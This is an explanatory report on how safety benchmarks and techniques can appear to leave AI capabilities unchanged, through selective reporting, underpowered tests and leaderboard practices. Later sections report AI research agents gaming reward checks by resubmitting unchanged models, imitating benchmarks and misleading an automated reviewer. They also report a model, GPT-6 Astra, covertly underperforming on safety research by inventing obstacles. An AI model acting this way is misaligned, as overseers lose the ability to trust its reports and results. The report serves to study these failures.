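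Switching to a different correlation statistic can move a result across a fixed threshold. Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's τ for the same data. On their fitted line, a τ of 0.30 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.47. Spearman's correlation, which the 40% threshold is based on, is usually much closer to Pearson's. An author who reported a τ of 0.30 as "a rank correlation of 0.30" would be accurate, but many readers would wrongly compare it with the 40% threshold.

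*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) shows that choosing which test results to report can reverse a conclusion. It compared two standard methods of sorting data into two classes on 66 public datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did better on average than logistic regression, a simpler method. When the researchers reported only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, it appeared to be the better method. They did this deliberately to test a defence against cherry-picking, so the result shows that selective reporting can have this effect, but not how often anyone does it.

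### Publishing the best of several results

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI evaluation concerns capability scores. Chatbot Arena rates models using users' votes on pairs of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers tested many private versions of a model before releasing one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Ratings for the versions they held back remained unpublished. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 versions then released one model, which took second place.

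To see how much luck could affect ratings, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the website's operators. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of around 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this.

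LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It objected that the simulated gain, put at more than 100 points in an earlier version of the paper, depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes raise the best rating by about 11 points, and said that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap.

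The overlap is correct, but even if two identical copies get different ratings purely by chance, a developer who publishes only the higher one tends to overstate the model's performance. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, thought LMArena's initial response avoided this point, because developers could still withdraw the other versions without their scores being published. LMArena did say that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

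*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the website, distinguishes two gains a developer can make by testing many versions. The developer may find a version that really is better, which is part of what a benchmark is for, or one that was only lucky, in which case new votes will correct its rating. Neither defence works well for a capabilities correlation. Choosing the best of 27 models can give users a better model, but choosing the lowest of 27 correlations for a finished benchmark leaves the benchmark unchanged. The website also keeps collecting votes, whereas few authors recalculate a correlation after publishing it.

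In an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, came close to acknowledging deliberate gaming. He described the Llama 4 results as "fudged a little bit" and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The account is second-hand and concerns capability results. No comparable statement about a safety benchmark's correlation has become public, but a team that tried several panels and published only one would leave little evidence of it.

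### The chance of a low correlation after several tries

Luck alone can put a benchmark under the 40% line. Suppose the correlation across all the models a team might have tested is 0.6. The figure for any particular panel will vary around that value. A standard method converts each correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

because *z* varies in a nearly normal way, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. A correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.693 and a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.424, so the panel has to fall short by 0.269. With 26 models the standard deviation is 0.209, and a shortfall of that size or more happens about once in ten panels. With ten models the standard deviation is 0.378, and it happens about once in four. The method is exact enough for Pearson correlations, and rank correlations vary slightly more.

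A team that tries five independent panels and publishes the lowest result has a much better chance:

26 models: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

10 models: 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

In practice, repeated tries at measuring the correlation are not independent. Any two panels of 20 models from a pool of 26 share at least 14 models. Models from the same family tend to get the same questions wrong, so swapping one for another has little effect on the result, and different scoring rules are applied to the same answers. If the first panel gives a high correlation, a second that overlaps with it probably will too.

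Yang and Chen estimated this effect for leaderboards, using Meta's 27 private versions as an example. They calculated how large a lead must be to count as evidence when the developer has picked the best of 27 related models. The required lead was the same as for 5 to 19 independent models, depending on how similar the 27 were. If repeated attempts to get a low correlation behaved the same way, 27 related panels of 26 models each would give a 41% to 86% chance of at least one correlation below 0.40, compared with 94% for independent panels. This is only an analogy, because overlapping panels may be more or less alike than versions of one model.

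The similarity of the tries matters less if an author looks at the data first, because the author can then see which models raise the correlation and find a reason to exclude them. There are 2,600 ways to drop three models from a panel of 26, and a short program can check them all. The reason given might be any of the usual ones, such as an outdated model, a near-duplicate or too many badly formatted answers. The audit of agent-safety benchmarks also excluded models, for example when fewer than 90% of a model's answers on R-Judge were usable, but its rules did not depend on the direction of the results.

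Even if every team tries only once, a funder who picks the best result also selects for luck, which is the regressional effect described earlier. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) call this the winner's curse and estimate that it inflated the top scores on 14 AI benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

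The same thing would happen in a competition for the lowest capabilities correlation. If ten teams each entered a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.6 and measured it once on their own panel of 26 models, the lowest of the ten results would typically be about 0.35. The winner would be under the 40% line even though no team had committed misconduct.

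## How a safety technique can appear to leave capabilities unchanged

A capabilities correlation describes a benchmark rather than a safety technique. To support a new technique, such as a way of training a model to resist jailbreaks, researchers usually run a safety benchmark and a few capability benchmarks on one model before and after applying it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. If the safety score rises and the capability scores barely move, they report that the technique improves safety and preserves general capability.

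Most teams run capability tests to look for losses, because developers are reluctant to adopt a technique that makes their models worse. A capability externality is a gain, so a check for losses can miss it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems such as deception and sycophancy. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests lay entirely below the original model's. A method that raised all three scores by 20 points would have passed this check.

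To support a claim of no gain, the tests need to cover the abilities the technique could improve and include enough questions to detect a gain that matters. Researchers also need to bring out the model's full ability both with and without the technique, and the model needs to resemble those that developers will apply it to. A team that falls short on any of these is more likely to find "no change", whether or not it intends to. The papers discussed below contain no sign that anyone weakened a capability test on purpose.

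### Why "no significant change" can hide a gain

Suppose a model answers about 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and a team compares its scores before and after a technique as if they came from two separate sets of questions. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/1,000) ≈ 2.05 percentage points

A difference counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that level, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total:

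2.80 × 2.05 ≈ 5.7 points

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The comparison has at least 80% power only for differences of about 5.7 points or more. If the technique really raises accuracy by 3 points, the power is about 31%, so the team would report "no significant change" more than two times out of three.

### Comparing answers question by question

The team can make a much better comparison with the same data, because the model answered the same questions both times. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar showed that only the questions whose result changed matter for this comparison. If a technique has no effect on accuracy, changes from wrong to right should be about as common as changes from right to wrong.

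Suppose the model gets 700 of the 1,000 questions right before the technique and 730 after it. Of the 100 questions whose result changed, 65 went from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 250 tries, so the gain is very probably real. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.0 to 5.0 percentage points. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, the interval would be −1.0 to 7.0 and the gain would not be statistically significant.

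The table shows the smallest difference that each method has an 80% chance of detecting, for a model with 70% accuracy. The paired figures assume that the result changes on 10% of the questions.

| Questions | Unpaired comparison | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 14,042 (all of MMLU) | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |

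In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed a version of McNemar's test to check whether a change meant to make a model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate. They found that the test could detect drops as small as 0.3 points. It detects only drops, but a researcher could reverse it to detect gains.

*SecJev* (2026) describes small models trained to make security decisions. After training, the score of the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, fell from 68.45% to 66.01% on a test of general decisions from new sources. The paired 95% interval for the change ran from −4.73 to −0.15 points, which excludes zero. The larger models' scores changed by at most 0.46 points on that test.

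A paired test requires each model's result on every question, so readers can't run one on two published averages. The test also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because training a model twice with the same technique but different random seeds produces two different models, and an interval calculated from one doesn't include that variation. Kübler and colleagues add that even an unchanged model can answer differently on different hardware.

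### Putting the burden of proof on "no change"

Even a paired test can only provide evidence of a change, and a team that uses too few questions will usually find none. Equivalence testing instead requires the team to first declare a margin, the largest change it would treat as negligible, and then show that the true change is smaller. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), which uses the method to compare translation scores, describes this as shifting the burden of proof.

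The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, one test must rule out a gain of 2 points or more and the other a loss that large. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −2 and 2. A benchmark with few questions produces an interval too wide to pass, so the procedure gives a team that wants to claim no change a reason to use more questions.

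In the example above, the 90% interval for the gain runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points. The claim of no change fails with a margin of 2 points but passes with a margin of 5, even though the gain is almost certainly real. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the two languages for four models, but still classes the two versions as equivalent because its margin is 10 points. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, used a margin of 5 points, which was as large as the effect in question.

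A team that chose its margin after seeing the results could make almost any claim pass. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale on the grounds that it is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. For capability externalities, the margin should depend on how large a gain would matter, but researchers haven't agreed on a figure.

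Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions a test needs. The study concerns compression, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. If *f* is the share of questions whose result changes and *m* is the margin, both written as fractions, the number required is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *f*/*m*²

On MMLU, compression typically changed the result on 14% of questions, so a paired comparison with a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions, while an unpaired one would need 7,727. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of questions needed. Safety training may change more answers than compression does, which would also increase that number.

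The 80% power Singh reports for these figures applies to each one-sided test separately. When the true change is zero, both tests succeed together only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 3,000 questions instead of 2,164. A funder who cares only about capability externalities can skip the test for losses, in which case 2,164 questions are enough for 80% power.

Singh also checked 16 published claims that compression had left a model's benchmark results equivalent or nearly so, and none had declared a margin in advance. In a separate collection of 1,707 before-and-after comparisons, accuracy was exactly the same in 145, but in 128 of those the model got different questions right. An unchanged average can therefore hide a gain on one kind of question and an equal loss on another.

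### What six recent papers tested

Six papers from 2026, including one by Chen and colleagues, illustrate how capability checks on safety techniques vary, although they are too few to represent the field. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues) trains models to respond the same way with and without a manipulative addition to the prompt. *The Assistant Axis* limits a model's internal activity to keep the model close to its usual character as a helpful assistant. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* adds a monitor that steers conversations away from harm. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tests extra training meant to limit misalignment caused by later fine-tuning, and *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* trains a model on threat-related images.

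Several of them use IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. An asterisk marks the size of the standard public test set.

| Paper | Models | Capability tests and number of questions | How it reports the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Five, with 2 to 7 billion parameters | MMLU (300), GSM8K (200), IFEval (200) | 95% interval for each score |
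| Han and colleagues | Five, with 4 to 30 billion parameters | GPQA-Diamond (198\*), IFEval (541\*), MATH-500 (500\*) | 95% interval for each score |
| *The Assistant Axis* | Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | IFEval (541), MMLU-Pro (1,400), GSM8K (1,000), EQ-Bench (171) | Percentage change in each score, also added up across tests |
| *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B | MMLU (14,042\*), TruthfulQA (817\*), MultiChallenge | Change in points |
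| *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* | Models fine-tuned in five styles | Eight tests, including GPQA-Diamond (198\*) and AIME 2025 (30\*) | Average over the five styles, with standard errors |
| *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMLU (14,042\*), MMMU | Two scores and their difference |

None of the methods in the last column is an equivalence test. The claims also vary in strength. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* concludes only that a catastrophic loss of capability is not an obvious explanation for its results, which even a small test can support. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* concludes that its technique preserves general capabilities, after MMLU accuracy fell from 68.52% to 68.13%. It calls the drop normal for this kind of training and cites an earlier method whose effect on MMLU ranged from −0.08 to +1.79 points. A reader looking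 for capability externalities would consider a gain of 1.79 points on 14,042 questions a finding.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, IFEval scores fell for the best method on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but every method passed the capability check. With 200 questions, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail, and Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged. The ten results are more informative together than separately. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen about once in 1,000 tries. The true probability is higher because the ten tests share the same questions and only five original models, but the pattern still points to a real loss. The same kind of check could also miss ten small gains.

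### How a real gain can stay out of the scores

Adding more questions doesn't help if a test is too easy or omits the relevant skill. A model that already gets 97% of a test right can gain at most 3 percentage points, however much its reasoning improves. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their three tests don't cover programming, long documents or the quality of conversation. *The Assistant Axis* includes EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, because the team suspected that its technique might weaken such skills. A team looking for externalities could similarly choose tests by asking which abilities its technique is most likely to improve.

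Measured capability also depends on elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools and tuning to bring out a model's full ability. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's GSM8K responses, measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a safety technique makes a model write longer explanations, and the scoring program then misses some of its correct answers, those misses could cancel out a real improvement in mathematics. Chen and colleagues let their models write out the steps on GSM8K because models of this size score so low when they give only the final answer that the test could not detect a real loss.

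Safety behaviour can lower test scores directly. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, the small losses on MMLU were concentrated in law and medicine, partly because the monitor misclassified exam questions about patients as real requests for medical advice. The model may still have been able to answer them. A technique that improved a model's medical reasoning but also made it refer more questions to a doctor could therefore leave its MMLU score unchanged.

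Results from small models may not hold for large ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no loss of unrelated capabilities after removing text about dangerous biology from training data, but its models had 6.9 billion parameters and were not trained to compete with the best models of that size. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training and found that many work only once a model is large enough. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step usually helped larger models more, so a test on a small model could have shown no gain.

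The choice of starting model also matters, because a model already trained extensively to follow instructions has less to gain from a technique that teaches the same skill. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes safety training that takes place before a model learns to act as an assistant. It reports that this training also supported the unfinished models' performance on general tasks, and that after the next stage of training, general capability was preserved or competitive with other methods. A team that tested only the finished models could miss the earlier benefit, but a developer who used the technique to reduce later training would still receive it.

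Teams also decide which version of a technique to feature. *The Assistant Axis* tried many settings and chose the one with the best balance between safety and capability. That setting cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance, and the paper reports that some other settings slightly improved scores on some capability tests. A team with a reason to hide such gains could omit those settings or publish them in a separate capabilities paper, and the before-and-after result in the safety paper would still be accurate.

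### Compute as a common unit

Even when a team reports a gain, a change of 3 points is hard to interpret, because 3 points may be a large improvement on one test and a trivial one on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* reaches a certain score with the technique, and an ordinary model would need *C*′ to reach the same score, then

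Compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*

Suppose accuracy on a test rises by 5 points every time developers use ten times as much computation. A gain of 3 points would then require 10^(3/5), or about four times, as much computation. An unpaired test with 1,000 questions can barely detect a gain of 5.7 points, which would require about 14 times as much. On a test where scores rise faster with computation, the same gain would require less.

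Most of the techniques in the 2023 review had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. But the gains were often limited to certain tasks. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a gain of more than 20 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, but no significant improvement in translation. A team could therefore report a large gain or none, depending on which test it chose.

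One case involves TruthfulQA, which Ren and colleagues examined as a safety benchmark. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to use a web browser, generated several answers to each question and submitted the one that a second model rated highest. This method improved a small GPT-3 model's TruthfulQA score more than increasing the model's size did, though the size increase took 220 times as much computation. A researcher could present the improvement as a gain in truthfulness, although much of it may have come from looking things up.

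These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since developers routinely train current models to reason step by step and use tools. Even at the time, Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. They relied on other teams' published results instead of running their own experiments, and often had only enough data for a lower limit. They found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from more recent models.

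The review also shows why testing a technique on one model can't reveal what other researchers will do with it. Training a model on carefully cleaned scientific text had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67 on mathematics tests. When the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the gain was more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests. A test of the cleaned text alone could not have shown what the combination would achieve. A safety technique with no measurable effect on capabilities today could likewise improve them once someone combines it with another method.

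### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety technique with a large effect on capability. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT in two steps. It first trained GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, and then used a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, to reward better answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.31% of the computation used to train the original model, and give three results:

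| Type of test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | More than 3,900 |
| Some other language benchmarks | More than 130 |
| Many other language benchmarks | No gain |

A team that ran only benchmarks of the last type could have accurately reported that the technique left capabilities unchanged, even though it made the model far more useful.

Hendrycks and Mazeika criticise using human feedback this way. They point out that recommendation, advertising, search and translation systems also learn from users' preferences, so the method is hardly specific to safety. When people rate answers across general tasks such as summarising text or writing code, training on their ratings can amount to making the model more intelligent. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather safety researchers taught models lasting human values, such as the worth of knowledge and friendship, because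 they expect this to have smaller capability externalities.

Part of Paul Christiano's defence, described earlier, is that simpler methods worked nearly as well. The InstructGPT estimates can't confirm or refute this because they cover both training steps together, and the first step, learning from examples, is one of those simpler methods. If most of the gain came from the examples, human feedback added little capability and the criticism is much weaker. To find out, researchers would have to compare the finished model with one that had only learned from examples, instead of with the original GPT-3.

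That comparison would still not show whether the work was worth doing, which also depends on how soon other developers would have adopted the method anyway and how much the experience helped later safety research.

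## What changes when AI systems do the research and the screening

AI agents can now devise a training method, run the experiment and write up the result with little human help. Other AI systems can score proposals and papers before a person reads them. An agent can try hundreds of variants in the time a person needs for a few, so it has many more chances to find a flattering result. None of the experiments below rewarded an AI system for a low capabilities correlation or for a technique that leaves capability unchanged. They show how such systems choose tests, select results and judge research in general, so applying them to capability externalities is an inference.

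### How AI research systems choose tests and results

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task, deciding whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, that could not have been in either system's training data. They then looked for four kinds of bad practice.

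In a test of how AI research systems choose benchmarks, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and were listed under random names in random order. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of 945 runs. A random choice would produce that result about once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist v2 preferred datasets on which earlier methods had scored well. The easiest of five difficulty tiers accounted for 47.1% of its choices when it could see the earlier scores, and 18.0% when it could not.

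The way these systems choose datasets could distort a capability check, even though Luo and colleagues did not find that the systems favoured datasets on which their own methods did well. A test with high existing scores leaves little room for improvement, so a system that picks such tests to check a safety technique will tend to find no capability gain. If a system takes the first tests on a list, whoever wrote the list decides what the check measures.

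Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems peeked at the test data. They gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a method that hadn't peeked could hardly score above 80% or 70%. They found no peeking, but both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or data they had made up, without disclosing it in the paper. In one run, Agent Laboratory reported 71%, above the 70% ceiling, because it had tested on a subset. A capabilities correlation computed from a shortened test would contain more noise, which usually lowers the correlation.

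To test how AI systems choose metrics, Luo and colleagues supplied two equally valid accuracy metrics and added errors that lowered one score more than the other. Neither system reported only the better score. But their choices were arbitrary, depending partly on which metric the instructions listed first, and a system sometimes substituted its own metric.

The clearest fault was that both systems used test results to choose which version of a project to write up. Each system tries several versions and picks one with an internal scoring step. Good practice is to choose using training and validation data, and to use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five versions with a clear order from best to worst and reversed their test results, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The scoring steps of both systems favoured versions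 with good test results even when the other results were weak.

A pipeline that scored its own drafts partly on their capabilities correlation would have the same fault, and would tend to publish the draft with the luckiest score. The exact rates are out of date, because both systems ran on much weaker models than current agents do. But the fault comes from what the developers included in the scoring step, so a stronger model would not necessarily remove it.

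### Agents that search for safety gains

Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten alignment failures in small models, provide more recent evidence on a much larger search. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. The best method for a failure was typically the winner among about 150. For each safety benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

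Closed fraction = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

They ranked methods by the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, so an agent couldn't win by improving on only one. A method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third has a geometric mean of 17%, but an ordinary average of 34%.

The capability check rejected only clear losses in capability, so it neither rewarded nor penalised gains. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents would game a measure of capability externality. The search may have favoured methods that raise capability, since more capable models do better on some safety benchmarks. One rule barred the agents from training a model on a stronger model's answers, which removed an obvious source of such gains.

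An agent that could keep trying also had an easier time satisfying the check than a person with one attempt. For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and could not revise them after seeing results. Ideas that failed the capability check scored zero, and for three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero. An agent whose method failed could drop it and propose another. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. A funder who required every technique to pass a capability test would give a similar advantage to applicants who had the resources for a long search.

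One abstract of the paper by Chen and colleagues says the agents improved safety while "largely preserving general capability", but the copy on Anthropic's website omits "largely". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the capability tests covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure.

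The study also gives direct evidence that agents look for lucky results without being told to. An AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and a second review confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that noise would raise its score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. Some cases involved more than one of these.

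Cheating rarely helped. Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. But the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent rewarded for low correlations could similarly resubmit a benchmark to one model panel after another, though nobody has tested whether it would.

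### The effect of hundreds of tries

Suppose a benchmark has a true correlation of about 0.69 with capability. On a panel of 26 models, it has roughly a 2% chance of measuring below 0.40. A person who tries five unrelated panels has about a 10% chance of getting at least one pass. If an agent produces 200 equally poor variants and tests each one once, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

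The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one variant also passes a second test on a fresh panel.

| Variants tried | At least one passes by luck | At least one passes twice by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 4% |
| 200 | 98% | 8% |

These figures assume that each variant's chance of passing by luck is independent of the others'. Variants of one benchmark share questions, and their panels share models, so 200 of them may be equivalent to only 50 independent ones. The chance that at least one passes by luck would then be 64%, which is still far too high for a pass to be strong evidence.

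A long search can also find good benchmarks. Suppose five of the 200 variants really are separate from capability and pass every time. About four of the other 195 will pass by luck, so nearly half of the passing variants are flukes. A second test on new models would leave the five good variants and an average of 0.08 flukes.

The second test works only if it plays no part in the search. If an agent sees the result, changes its benchmark and tries again, it is now optimising against the new panel as well as the old one. Chen and colleagues faced this problem with their safety scores. They used a held-out benchmark to choose between the leading methods, so it no longer counted as an untouched test for that choice. For the final check they used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and they did not use its results to select anything.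 Panels for a capabilities correlation are harder to replace, because the number of models is limited and many of them are closely related.

### Unequal effort on safety research

An agent can also distort a measurement by doing the work badly. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, one of their 2026 models, added unnecessary steps to safety tasks, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

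To test the pattern, the researchers gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when told the work was safety research, and about 16% when told it was capability research. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the original sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not shown the problem.

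The experiment did not involve capability checks, but their results also depend on the tester's effort. Suppose an agent tests a model after safety training, puts little work into bringing out its full ability, and compares the result with a score the developer published earlier. A real gain could then look like no change. If the same agent ran both tests equally badly, much of the error would cancel out, although the tests could still miss an ability that only shows up with good prompts or tools.

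### AI systems as judges of proposals

Automated triage is the use of AI systems to sort or score proposals and papers before human reviewers do, or in their place. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge safety research by measuring how often the models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

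The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so this is barely better than guessing. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly different from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

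The human figure of 77% also needs care, because it applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. Changing which pairs they removed at the last step would have put the figure anywhere from 70% to 82%. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In a forum thread about *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

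Some of the models' mistakes would be easy for applicants to exploit. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, although they were instructed to judge the idea itself. This seemed to drive 42% of the models' decisions when both proposals addressed the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

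Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm estimate, but they resemble a funding competition, where every applicant responds to the same call. An applicant could gain by repeating the call's wording, so if a call asked for low capability externalities, proposals would probably contain more promises of them. *Appendix B — Grant Proposal*, which seeks money to compare AI and human evaluations of research, already promises "no general capabilities development" in a heading. The promise may well be true, since the project is about measurement, but a screener that reads only the proposal cannot check it.

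TASTE doesn't test whether a model can spot a capability externality. The researchers' marking guide covers the importance of the question, the quality of the approach and whether the work adds anything new, but not effects on capability. A proposal that would greatly speed up AI development could therefore receive a 5. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Its labels come from human reviewers' soundness scores, which measure whether the method would work, not what else it might lead to.

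TASTE may itself have a capability externality. A reader on the forum argued that it is almost the same as a benchmark for general research judgement, which Anthropic could use to improve its models. One of TASTE's creators agreed that the method for collecting reliable human preferences could also help capability research, but expected safety researchers to use it much more. The creator also argued that skill at judging one kind of research probably doesn't transfer easily to others, since models would already be much stronger if it did. Neither had a measurement. A correlation between TASTE scores and capability would not settle the dispute, which is about what developers will do with the benchmark.

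### AI systems as reviewers of finished papers

AI-generated papers have already passed human peer review. Luo and colleagues mention 2025 acceptances at ICLR workshops and the main ACL conference on language processing, with varying amounts of human involvement. They warn that this gives unscrupulous researchers a reason to flood conferences with such papers.

*BadScientist* (2025) examines what could happen when AI systems also do the reviewing. In the experiment, one agent invents papers that look convincing but are scientifically unsound. A second agent reviews them using three OpenAI models and an acceptance standard based on ICLR 2025 data, and another model checks for signs of misconduct. The paper cites earlier evidence that AI reviewers miss critical flaws and that authors can manipulate them with hidden instructions.

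This set-up tests whether a reviewer can recognise unsound work in general and does not involve capability externalities. Researchers could adapt it by writing two versions of the same safety paper, one reporting a gain on a large capability test and the other reporting "no significant change" on a test too small to detect the gain. If AI reviewers gave the second version a higher score, authors would have a reason to run smaller tests. The experiment would need human reviewers for comparison, because they might make the same mistake.

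Selective reporting is a harder problem for any reviewer, human or AI, because the paper doesn't show the analyses its authors left out. Luo and colleagues found that existing AI reviewing systems evaluate only the final paper.

### What automated pipelines make easier to check

An automated pipeline can save every run, including those that never reach the paper. Luo and colleagues measured how much these records help an AI auditor decide whether research by AI systems contains any of the faults they were looking for. The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the paper and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. Luo and colleagues want journals to require these records because of this improvement, but the auditor still got about one case in four wrong.

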